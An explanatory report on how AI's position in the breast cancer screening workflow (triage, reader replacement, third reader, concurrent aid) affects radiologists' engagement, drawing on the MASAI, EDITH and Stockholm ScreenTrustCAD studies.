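# How AI's position in the breast screening workflow shapes radiologists' engagement

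## How screening mammograms are read and where AI can be placed

Breast cancer screening uses regular X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers in women without symptoms, while the cancers are small and easier to treat. Many European countries have organised programmes that invite every woman within a certain age range. The NHS programme in the UK invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, and BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Specialists check the mammograms for signs of cancer, and in most European programmes two of them read each woman's images.

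In the last few years, screening programmes have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. They use image-recognition systems trained on large collections of past mammograms. These systems score each exam for how likely it is to show cancer, and most can also mark suspicious areas. A programme can use the system before anyone has read the exam, in place of one of the two specialists, alongside them or after them. The specialists have rather different jobs depending on where the system is placed, even when the software is the same.

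### Two readers and arbitration

A standard exam consists of four images, showing each breast from above and from the side. Programmes call the person who interprets them a reader. This is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical imaging, though in the UK some radiographers also qualify. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median reading time of 25 seconds in the Norwegian screening database for 2024, and a mean of 41 seconds after excluding the few readings longer than ten minutes. In that time the reader looks for masses, specks of calcium, distorted tissue and differences between the two breasts, and compares the images with any from earlier screenings.

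In double reading, two readers assess each exam. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest this over single reading, with consensus or arbitration when the two disagree. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Readers flag exams they find suspicious, and in arbitration one or more readers decide whether a flagged exam justifies calling the woman back for more tests. Swedish and German programmes call this step a consensus discussion or consensus conference. A recalled woman has more X-rays and usually an ultrasound scan. If doubt remains, she has a core biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small tissue sample with a needle. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

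Programmes differ on whether the second reader can see what the first decided. Norwegian readers work independently. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the exams of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. Of these centres, 23 let the second reader see the first opinion, 14 hid it and six used both approaches.

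Seeing the first reader's opinion seems to influence second readers only when the first reader has flagged the exam. When the first reader had flagged a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also flagged her in 74.7% of cases if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed the exam, the second reader flagged about 2.3% of cases either way. Part of the overall gap in recall between the two kinds of centre probably has other causes, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also flagged fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded. The finding still gives some reason to expect that a visible AI flag would influence readers, although they may not give software the same weight as a colleague.

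The other difference is which exams go to arbitration. Every English centre in Cooper and colleagues' data arbitrated disagreements, most of them in a group and the rest through a third reader, and some also arbitrated exams that both readers had flagged. Norway sends every exam flagged by either reader to a consensus meeting. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two London centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The centre that arbitrated only disagreements sent 3.9% of exams to arbitration, and the centre that arbitrated all flagged exams sent 11.3%. Readers at the second centre also flagged more healthy women to begin with, perhaps because they knew that colleagues would check every flag. After arbitration, the two centres recalled almost the same share of women. How freely readers flag apparently depends on what happens to the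 flag afterwards, so using AI to change that step may also change how they flag.

### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and two readers each read every exam, producing 2,000 readings. Each reader flags 50 exams and they agree on 30 of them, so 70 women have at least one flag. If the programme arbitrates only disagreements, it recalls those 30 women directly, and the arbitrators consider the other 40 and recall ten, for a total of 40 recalls. If the programme arbitrates every flag, the arbitrators consider all 70 women, and we assume they recall the same 40. Six of the 40 recalled women have cancer.

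The recall rate, the share of screened women the programme calls back, is then 4%. The cancer detection rate is six per 1,000. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 6 out of 40, or 15%. The English *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* defines PPV the same way, and counts both invasive cancers and those still confined to the milk ducts. The other 34 recalled women did not have cancer but had further tests, and some had a biopsy. In 2024, Norway sent 7.2% of exams to consensus, recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%, which gives a PPV of about 20%.

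None of these figures measures what the readers missed. To measure that, a programme has to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. If two of the 1,000 women have an interval cancer, screening found six of eight cancers, a sensitivity of 75%. Its specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, is 958 out of 992, or about 97%. Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. Warren and colleagues report only 48% for ordinary double reading because they also counted cancers found at the next screening round three years later, many of which no reader could have been expected to see.

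If AI replaces the second reader, human readings fall from 2,000 to 1,000. The AI scores each exam, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an exam is flagged. At a threshold where the AI flags 50 exams, 30 of which the reader also flags, nothing else changes. At a lower threshold where the AI flags 100 exams, 35 of which the reader also flags, disagreements double from 40 to 80. If the arbitrators then recall 50 women and find one more cancer, the PPV falls to 14%. If they dismiss all the additional flags, recall and detection stay the same and the lower threshold only adds arbitration. If a higher threshold leads to 30 recalls and five cancers found, the PPV rises to 17%, but one more cancer is missed.

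Small changes in the AI's score threshold can have large effects. Elhakim and colleagues (2023) simulated AI as one of two readers on 257,671 Danish exams, using an AI that gave scores of up to 10. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the results for two thresholds. At 9.57, the recall rate was 3.36%, with 5.5 cancers detected per 1,000 women. At 9.71, it was 2.71%, with 5.1 cancers per 1,000. Human double reading had recalled 2.70% of women and detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000. Recall rates for reading with AI therefore mean little unless the threshold is also reported.

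### Why programmes want AI

The main reason is a shortage of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists in 2025 than it needed, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts a 40% gap by 2030. Hovda and colleagues estimate that removing one of the two readers in double reading would free only about 4.5% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres, because reading screening mammograms takes up just 9% of their work. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would use up more time than that, because each recalled woman needs about an hour of a radiologist's time.

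### The positions AI can take

The table sets out six positions by what they leave for the human reader. Programmes can combine them.

| Position | What humans read | When the AI's opinion comes in | What the human knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Every exam; one reader for low scores, two for high | Before anyone reads | Often the risk group, from the queue the exam arrives in; sometimes the score and marks as well |
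| Reader replacement | Every exam once, then arbitration | Alongside the remaining reader, and compared afterwards | Nothing while reading; the AI's flag at arbitration |
| Third reader | Every exam twice, then arbitration of a larger set | Alongside or after two human readings | Nothing while reading; at arbitration, that the AI flagged an exam both colleagues passed |
| Concurrent aid | Every exam, by one or two readers | During the reading | The score, the marks or both, on the screen |
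| Safety net | Every exam, and a few of them again | After a reader has judged the exam normal | That the AI rates the exam as highly suspicious |
| No human reading | Only exams above a low cut-off | Before anyone reads | For the excluded exams nobody sees anything; the rest are known to be exams the AI did not clear |

In triage, the AI scores each exam first, and the score determines how many people read it. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used this arrangement and added a concurrent aid by showing readers AI marks on the higher-scoring exams. Even if the software displays no score, readers who know that only high-scoring exams get two readers can roughly infer an exam's score from how many readers it is assigned. They also know that cancer will be very rare among the low-scoring exams. This knowledge could affect engagement by changing how closely they look, but the number of readings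 saved doesn't measure that effect.

When AI replaces one of the two readers, the remaining reader does not see the AI's result before deciding, provided that the programme blinds its readers. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in Stockholm, tested this arrangement. Radiologists instead encounter the AI's result at arbitration, and how often they do depends on local rules. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI, arbitrations rose by 142% (from 3.9% to 9.4% of exams) at the centre that had arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% (from 11.3% to 13.8%) at the centre that already arbitrated every flag. The net saving in reading time was still 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if one arbitration takes as much reader time as five single readings, as the study assumes.

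Some designs skip arbitration and recall every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI. Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues (2023) simulated this at a Munich centre, and Sossavi and colleagues report that the simulated recall rate was 25.5%, against 13.4% for the human readers. Both figures are unusually high because of the centre's population, and the 25.5% is an upper limit, but one would expect recall to rise when nobody filters the flags.

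Using AI as a third reader saves no reading, because two people still read each exam and the AI can only add exams to arbitration. The arbitrators then face the somewhat awkward case of an exam that the software flagged but two colleagues considered normal. When AI is a concurrent aid, readers see its marks and a score during the reading and decide how to use them. The AI's output does not count as a separate read, and the studies in Sossavi and colleagues' review set no threshold for it. A safety net also leaves the decision with the reader, but it shows the AI's result only after the reader has called an exam normal that the AI rated highly suspicious. PRAIM, a study of routine screening in Germany, included a warning of this kind.

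In the last position, AI handles some exams without a human reader. In the studies Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, designs in which AI clears the lowest-scoring exams by itself reduced the number of exams people read by 20% to 70%. Some designs also let AI automatically recall the women with the highest-scoring exams, so people read only those with intermediate scores. The European Commission's more cautious guidelines suggest using AI to support double reading and suggest not replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading, both based on evidence of very low certainty.

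Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million exams and found that triage designs lowered recalls by 11% with no loss of cancer detection. For reader replacement, they estimated a 12% rise in recalls, with an uncertainty range from a 10% fall to a 39% rise. Most of these studies were simulations on old exams. Where the AI disagreed with the reader, several simulations used the decision that arbitrators or the second reader had originally made without AI. Such simulations can count readings and flags, but they can't show how arbitrators would respond to AI flags, which they would often have to do under reader replacement.

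### What engagement means

Engagement here means how long a reader spends on an exam and the AI's assessment of it, which areas they look at, which of the AI's findings they check or overrule, and which decisions they are prepared to take responsibility for. It differs from agreement because a reader can examine an AI mark carefully and reject it, or accept it without checking.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) illustrates the distinction clearly. The researchers spent ten months from January 2019 observing radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, which used AI tools for lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. They studied 40 radiologists, watched more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. In each department, the radiologist formed a judgement before opening the AI's result.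 The result differed from that judgement in most cases, and none of the tools provided an explanation for its results.

The lung radiologists dealt with this by zooming in on the place the AI had marked, scrolling through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and checking older scans, and they regularly revised their first opinion as a result. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices" and the outcome "engaged augmentation". The breast radiologists did very little of this. They saw over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes each, and dismissed most of the marks after a perfunctory look, which one of them described as "blowing it off". The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and rarely changed their minds. The researchers call both groups' use of AI "unengaged augmentation", a term that covers ignoring the AI as well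 as accepting its output without reflection.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that unengaged use is close to automation. That describes unreflective acceptance well, but it fits the breast department less well, since a radiologist who dismisses nearly every AI mark is in effect reading alone. The study does establish that radiologists can open an AI result on every case and still make almost no use of it. It lacks long-term patient outcomes, however, so it leaves open whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the marks they did.

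In the study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists consulted all three tools after forming their own judgement, but their engagement still differed, so position alone doesn't explain the difference. The study suggests three likely causes: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much information the images gave them for checking a mark. European screening readers are probably closer to the breast department than to the lung department, at least in the time they have, given Norway's median reading time of 25 seconds.

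A reader who sees an AI opinion can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following the AI when the reader's own judgement would have been right, for instance by clearing a mammogram with a visible cancer because the AI's score is low, or recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked her image. Under-reliance is overruling the AI when it was right. A screening programme cannot detect either error from the rate of agreement alone. It also needs to know which women had cancer and, for automation bias, what the reader would have decided without the AI. Finding out what the reader would have decided usually takes an experiment.

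Another difficulty with under-reliance is that an AI can correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place. Arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study overruled the AI's flag in 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers were found later, 28 as interval cancers and 52 at the next screening round. Expert readers had marked the true location for 84 of the women. The AI had not located the cancer correctly in 36 of those 84, and it had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. An arbitrator who looked at a wrongly marked spot and found nothing there was reading the image properly. Good arbitrators will also overrule flags often when most flags are false, and arbitration in this study removed many false ones. Before arbitration, 11.8% of women without cancer had a flag from the reader or the AI, and after it, 3.2% of women without cancer were recalled.

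Researchers measure engagement in several ways, none of them sufficient alone. Reading time is the easiest to collect because screening software logs it, but the logs are imprecise. Norwegian readings in 2024 ran from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes, the longest presumably because the reader had left the screen. A short reading may also reflect an easy exam rather than low engagement. Eye-tracking, which records where a reader looks and for how long, measures attention more directly but needs special equipment. Routine records can provide the rate at which readers or arbitrators overturn AI flags. They can also provide the recall rate, though this depends on the threshold and the arbitration rule as well as the readers' behaviour.

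Measuring time, in particular, can fail to show a change in what people attend to. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, which presents evidence from clinical radiology, suggests that radiologists who saw an AI prediction stayed active but engaged less with the patient's clinical history and kept their assessments closer to the prediction. Some of that is reasonable, since a more precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the history's contribution fell about 2.6 times as much as it should have under a statistical model of rational weighting.

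## Randomised trials of AI that sorts exams

A randomised trial can show whether women fare better or worse under a new arrangement, because chance determines whether their exams go through it or the old one. Reading times and overturned flags show only how readers work. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage, with the AI's scores and marks visible to the readers. When its final results came out in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported final results, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The UK's EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, will test both triage and reader replacement.

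### What happened to an exam in MASAI

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report. Four screening sites in south-west Sweden took part, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the exams. Most of the women were attending ordinary screening, which Sweden offers every 18 months to two years from age 40 to 74. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

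After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the exam to one of two arms. The radiologists knew which arm it was in, but the woman and the radiographer did not. In the control arm, two radiologists read the exam without AI, and the second saw the first one's opinion, as was usual in Skåne. In the AI arm, the steps were as follows.

1. Transpara 1.7.0, a system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave the exam a score from 1 to 10. The scale should put roughly a tenth of exams at each level.
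2. Exams with scores of 1 to 9 went to a worklist for single reading, and exams with a score of 10 went to a worklist for double reading. Here too, the second reader saw the first reader's opinion.
3. The reader opened the exam already knowing its score, which appeared both in the worklist and on the image monitor.
4. The reader interpreted the images without any marks. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the reader then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Exams with lower scores had no marks, because the researchers wanted to limit distraction and false positives.
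5. The worklist labelled exams with scores above about 9.8, meant to be the highest 1%, as "10H". Readers had instructions to recall these women unless the AI's finding was obviously false.
6. The reader cleared the woman or recalled her, or first sent a difficult exam to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

The software failed to score 306 exams, 0.8% of the AI arm in the first report, and these went through ordinary double reading.

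The same 16 radiologists read exams in both arms. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read control exams (one to three) or exams with AI (four to six). Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reading worklist. Using the same readers kept differences in skill between the arms small, but any habit a radiologist picked up from working with the AI could have carried over into the control readings.

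Lång and colleagues showed readers the AI score before the consensus meeting "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that readers who knew how likely cancer was would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high scores. But readers might also miss more of the few cancers among women with low scores, since people tend to overlook things they rarely find. Lång and colleagues mention that the score could instead be hidden until the consensus meeting, an option for programmes worried about automation bias.

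### Results from the three reports

The trial randomised 105,934 women, and its results come from three reports. Lang and colleagues carried out an interim safety check on the first 80,033, mainly to confirm that detection had stayed above three cancers per 1,000 women. The two later reports include all but 19 of the women randomised. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection, recalls and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers over two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

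| Measure | Report | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Final, 2026 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | Final, 2026 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Final, 2026 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | All participants, 2025 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | All participants, 2025 | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| PPV | All participants, 2025 | 30% | 26% |
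| Readings | All participants, 2025 | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Exams sent to a consensus meeting | Interim, 2023 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

To meet its main goal, the trial had to show that the AI arm had at most 20% more interval cancers than the control arm. There were 82 in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the limit, so the trial met this goal, but it did not establish that AI support lowers the number of interval cancers. The journal's press release, reprinted by ecancer (2026) as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, announced a 12% reduction, but a gap of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer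 to 0.28 more. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the trial team acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the less favourable biological types (43 against 59). All three differences favour AI, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

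The evidence on detection is firmer. Hernström and colleagues found 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, a 29% higher detection rate (95% CI 9% to 51%). The AI arm had 83 more recalls but only seven more false positives (772 against 765), so the PPV rose. In the interim report, the increase was about 20% and fell just short of statistical significance.

Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers, and only slightly because fewer appeared afterwards. Counting both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared later, the AI arm had 420 known cancers and the control arm had 355. Randomisation should have given the two arms about the same number of women with cancer, so some in the control arm were probably still undiagnosed after two years. Many of their cancers would presumably be found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused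 harm. Finding either kind raises the AI arm's sensitivity, whether or not early detection helps the woman.

Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The AI arm had 68 of them and the control arm 45. The concern is less serious because about half of the additional cancers were high-grade, the more dangerous kind, and the lowest grade did not increase. Lång and colleagues expected later screening rounds to show whether the increase is a one-off effect of introducing a more sensitive method.

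The AI arm had 44.3% fewer readings than the control arm in the interim report and 44.2% fewer in the full population. In the interim report, the control arm had 83,231 readings and the AI arm had 46,345. The AI arm's total matches the sum of 36,815 single readings, 5,750 readings of exams with a score of 10, 612 readings of exams the AI failed to score, and 3,168 readings by pairs of radiologists in consensus meetings. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from reading 36,815 exams once instead of twice.

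Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, so 44% fewer readings may not mean that radiologists saved 44% of their time. They estimated that the AI arm saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming a constant rate of 50 exams an hour. Exams with marks probably took longer than that average, because the reader went through them twice. Exams with low scores may have taken less time, if readers relaxed. The share of exams sent to consensus meetings hardly changed, so these meetings did not reduce the saving. The researchers had feared that marks, and anxiety about reading alone, would increase that share.

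### How often a reader meets a cancer

Triage changes how often a radiologist can expect to find cancer in a worklist. The interim report gives the numbers of exams, recalls and cancers for each score, which are enough to calculate the cancer rate in each stream. The table leaves out the 306 exams without a score.

| AI score | Readers per exam | Exams | Cancers detected | Exams per cancer | Women recalled | PPV |
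|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | 259 (0.9%) | 2% |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 181 (2.8%) | 17% |
| All single-read exams | 1 | 36,815 | 36 | 1,023 | 440 (1.2%) | 8% |
| 10, without the 10H label | 2 | 2,385 | 72 | 33 | 227 (9.5%) | 32% |
| 10H | 2 | 490 | 136 | 4 | 189 (38.6%) | 72% |
| All double-read exams | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 416 (14.5%) | 50% |
| Control arm | 2 | 40,024 | 203 | 197 | 817 (2.0%) | 25% |

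A radiologist who reads 50 exams an hour would see a screen-detected cancer about once every four hours in the control arm, every 17 minutes in the double-reading worklist, and every 20 hours in the single-reading worklist. Among exams with scores of 1 to 7, the interval would be about 100 hours. Over a year of 5,000 exams, the radiologist would see about 25 such cancers under ordinary double reading, but only five in the single-reading worklist. The true numbers of cancers are slightly higher because some exams contain cancers that nobody detects. MASAI's readers moved between arms at random, so none of them worked a whole year like this. But in a programme that adopted triage for everyone, single-read exams would make up most of the job, since they accounted for 85% of readings before consensus in the AI arm.

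If radiologists had passed every exam scored 1 to 7 without looking at it, they would have missed six of the 244 cancers found in the AI arm (2.5%), and more than 99.9% of those decisions would have been right, judging by the cancers that screening detected. In a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 exams with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images in layers, sending only the high-scoring exams to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected (discussed in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Human reading of low-scoring exams found few cancers in MASAI and led to 253 false recalls, so a programme might reasonably question its value. However, some women with low scores had a lump or another symptom, which software that scores only the images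 does not take into account. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls in the single-read stream, against 11 of the 416 in the double-read stream.

Readers overruled the AI on both low and high scores. They recalled 259 women whose scores were between 1 and 7. They were supposed to recall women with the 10H label unless the finding was obviously false, but 301 of the 490 women with that label (61%) were ultimately not recalled. Automatic recall of all 490 would have raised the AI arm's recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%. Whether it would have found more cancers depends on how many of the 301 women had one, which was not yet known at the time of the interim report.

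### Effects the trial cannot separate

Readers in the AI arm read most exams alone, worked from sorted lists, knew every exam's score, saw marks on the higher-scoring exams and had a special instruction for the highest-scoring ones. The trial compared this whole package with ordinary double reading. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Removing the second reader should therefore have lowered detection slightly, if it changed it at all. Detection instead rose by 1.4 per 1,000, so something else in the package more than made up for the loss.

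The marks could have pointed readers to things they had overlooked. Readers could also have searched harder when they knew from the score that one exam in 14 contained a cancer, or the instruction to recall could have led them to recall women in doubtful cases. Most of the cancers were in exams with a score of 10, where all three features were present, so the breakdown by score doesn't show which of them was responsible. A trial could separate their effects by randomly hiding the marks or the scores within the same worklist. Until one does, a programme that wants triage without visible scores, for example to keep its readers' judgement independent, cannot assume that it would get MASAI's results.

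Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was the same in both arms. This is rather weak evidence, because the overall rate would also stay the same if readers recalled more healthy women with high scores and fewer with low scores, which is roughly what the design was meant to bring about. False positives also reflect only one kind of automation bias. The other kind, clearing a woman with a visible cancer because her score is low, would appear among the interval cancers. In the final results, the AI arm had no more interval cancers than the control arm, which is reassuring, but better detection elsewhere could have offset a small number of such errors. The researchers also warned that readers could rely too much on AI over time, once studies had shown it to be safe.

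Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team is now running the same AI on the control exams, which had no scores during the trial. The team can then compare exams with similar scores to see whether radiologists using AI had fewer false positives among low-scoring exams and missed fewer cancers among high-scoring ones. The comparison will be easiest to interpret for exams with a score of 10, because two people read them in both arms. For low-scoring exams, a drop in false positives could come from knowing the score or from having one reader instead of two, which by itself reduces false positives. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

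Even this will not show how the radiologists read the exams. The trial's planned outcomes did not include time per exam, where readers looked, or how each radiologist's reading differed with and without AI. Radiologists may have skimmed the low-scoring exams without doing much harm, because there was so little to find, or they may have read them as carefully as ever. MASAI's results are consistent with either. The difference matters to a screening programme because readers who skim offer little protection if the software starts to make mistakes, for instance after an update or a change of mammography machine. Eye-tracking experiments can examine how radiologists read directly, though with far fewer exams.

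### One region, one product and experienced readers

MASAI used one reading unit, one make of mammography machine, one version of one AI product and one round of screening. Lång and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that results will vary with the software and the image processing, but that differences between radiologists will probably matter more. If so, the trial's most important limit is its readers' experience. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 exams a year. Less experienced readers tend to recall more healthy women, and the researchers expect that the requirements for reading alone with AI will need revision.

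The rule that kept the least experienced readers away from the single-reading worklist could also have favoured the AI arm. The researchers answer that the effect would be small because only one of the 16 readers had less than two years' experience. That seems right for the comparison between the arms, but a programme with many new readers would still have to decide whether they may read alone.

AI products also change, and Transpara 1.7.0 was already in use when the trial began in 2021. The team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can run newer versions on them. This can show how the new scores would sort the exams, but not how radiologists would have responded to them. The sorting may also differ between populations. About a tenth of exams should have received each score, but in the interim report 21% had a score of 1 and only 7% had a score of 10. With the same cut-off, another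 country might send noticeably more exams to double reading and save less work.

Screening in Skåne differs from other programmes in ways that could affect readers too. Radiologists there recalled 2% of women without AI, a smaller share than in Norway, and second readers are not blinded. Women are also screened more often than in the UK, where the three-year interval gives a missed cancer more time to grow. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not part of the trial, said it lacked results on long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness. He saw the trial's approach as a realistic way to reorganise radiologists' work without replacing them.

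Other prospective studies only partly fill these gaps because they put AI in other positions in the workflow. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which single readers detected 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The pooled detection ratio for the three studies is 1.13 (range 0.83 to 1.55), but the reviewers advise against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

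### The EDITH trial in the UK

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick, is about six times as large as MASAI. Its planned enrolment is 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registry record, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025). The trial randomises clinic days, rather than individual women, equally among three arms, so all women who attend a centre on the same day have the same kind of reading unless they opt out.

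In the control arm, two people read each exam as usual. In the reader replacement arm, one person reads the exam and the AI then checks it for cancers the reader might have missed. In the triage arm, the AI first sorts exams by likelihood of cancer. One person then reads the low-likelihood exams and two people read the high-likelihood ones, all with access to the AI's result. A third reader or a panel arbitrates disagreements.

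EDITH therefore randomises both AI pathways, and its modelling concerns only costs. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing AI products on stored mammograms to compare their accuracy. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report on the launch in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, mentions only the replacement of one reader.

The triage arm resembles MASAI but treats the highest scores differently. In MASAI, readers could clear a woman with a 10H label by themselves. In EDITH, every exam with a very high score goes to arbitration, even if both readers considered it normal. The first two readers therefore don't make the final decision on these exams, which could change how they read them. At the London centre where colleagues checked every flag, readers flagged more healthy women. EDITH's readers may also flag exams more readily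 if they expect an arbitrator to look at them anyway, and they might put less effort into reading them.

Each centre will run all three arms with one randomly assigned AI product. Within a centre, only the software's position will change, and presumably much the same group of people will read for every arm. The registered plan is to compare each AI arm with the control arm, but the data should also allow a direct comparison between triage and reader replacement, which MASAI could not offer with its single AI arm. The triage arm again combines sorting with knowledge of the AI's result, so it will not separate their effects.

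The two primary outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers would regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI. They would accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. Recall rose by about 1.5 per 1,000 in MASAI, so a similar increase in the UK would probably be acceptable if the trial estimates it precisely enough. The secondary outcomes include arbitrations, interval cancers within three years, and readers' behaviour and performance. On reader behaviour and performance, the record lists the AI product and its threshold, the length of reading batches, time on task, and the readers' experience and reading volume. This is more than MASAI planned to collect about its readers, but it does not include eye-tracking.

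Recruitment started later than planned. The registry listed the first enrolment for 1 May 2026, but Cambridge did not announce the start until 23 November, according to Zhang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Cambridge University Hospitals was the first site to open. The trial will need three years to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The first main analysis will take place before the interval cancers are known. The final one will take place only after the women have attended a second round of screening or after more than three years of follow-up.

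The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for the specialty, has supported the trial with reservations. When the government announced the funding, the college's president, Katharine Halliday, said in the *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI had immense potential but carried major risks, and that expert clinical oversight would be essential. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the college welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to reduce delays for patients. The timetable supports that warning, because by 2030, when the college expects the shortage to be even worse, EDITH will have little or no evidence on interval cancers over the full three years between screenings.

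## The Stockholm study of AI as an independent reader

In MASAI, readers knew the AI's score before they opened an exam. When AI replaces a reader, radiologists see its result only at arbitration, where they sometimes judge an exam that the AI flagged and a colleague passed. ScreenTrustCAD, the prospective study in Stockholm, recorded thousands of such decisions about women attending ordinary screening. Arbitration panels recalled women far less often when only the AI had flagged the exam than when only a radiologist had, and researchers disagree about whether that was a mistake.

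### Three independent readings of every exam

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. The hospital already had two radiologists read each exam without seeing each other's opinion, and sent every exam that either of them flagged to a consensus discussion. The researchers added Insight MMG, an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit, as a third reader whose result the two radiologists could not see. If any of the three flagged the exam, a panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

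The study recorded all three opinions for each woman, so the researchers could work out afterwards which combinations of readers would have sent her to the panel. A woman flagged only by the second radiologist, for example, counted towards double reading by two radiologists but not towards the first radiologist plus AI. The study had no control group, but because it compared the combinations on the same women, differences between groups of women could not distort the result.

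In this design, every woman had the benefit of all three readings, so follow-up cannot show which interval cancers would have occurred under each arrangement. MASAI could compare interval cancers because its two arms consisted of different women.

One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The AI alone flagged 19 of the cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, which accounts for the difference. The researchers had chosen the AI's threshold, a score of 53.4, by testing it on 6,625 older exams. They aimed for a 2% gain in detection and got 4%. Recalls fell from 1,629 to 1,556, although the panel had 21% more exams to discuss.

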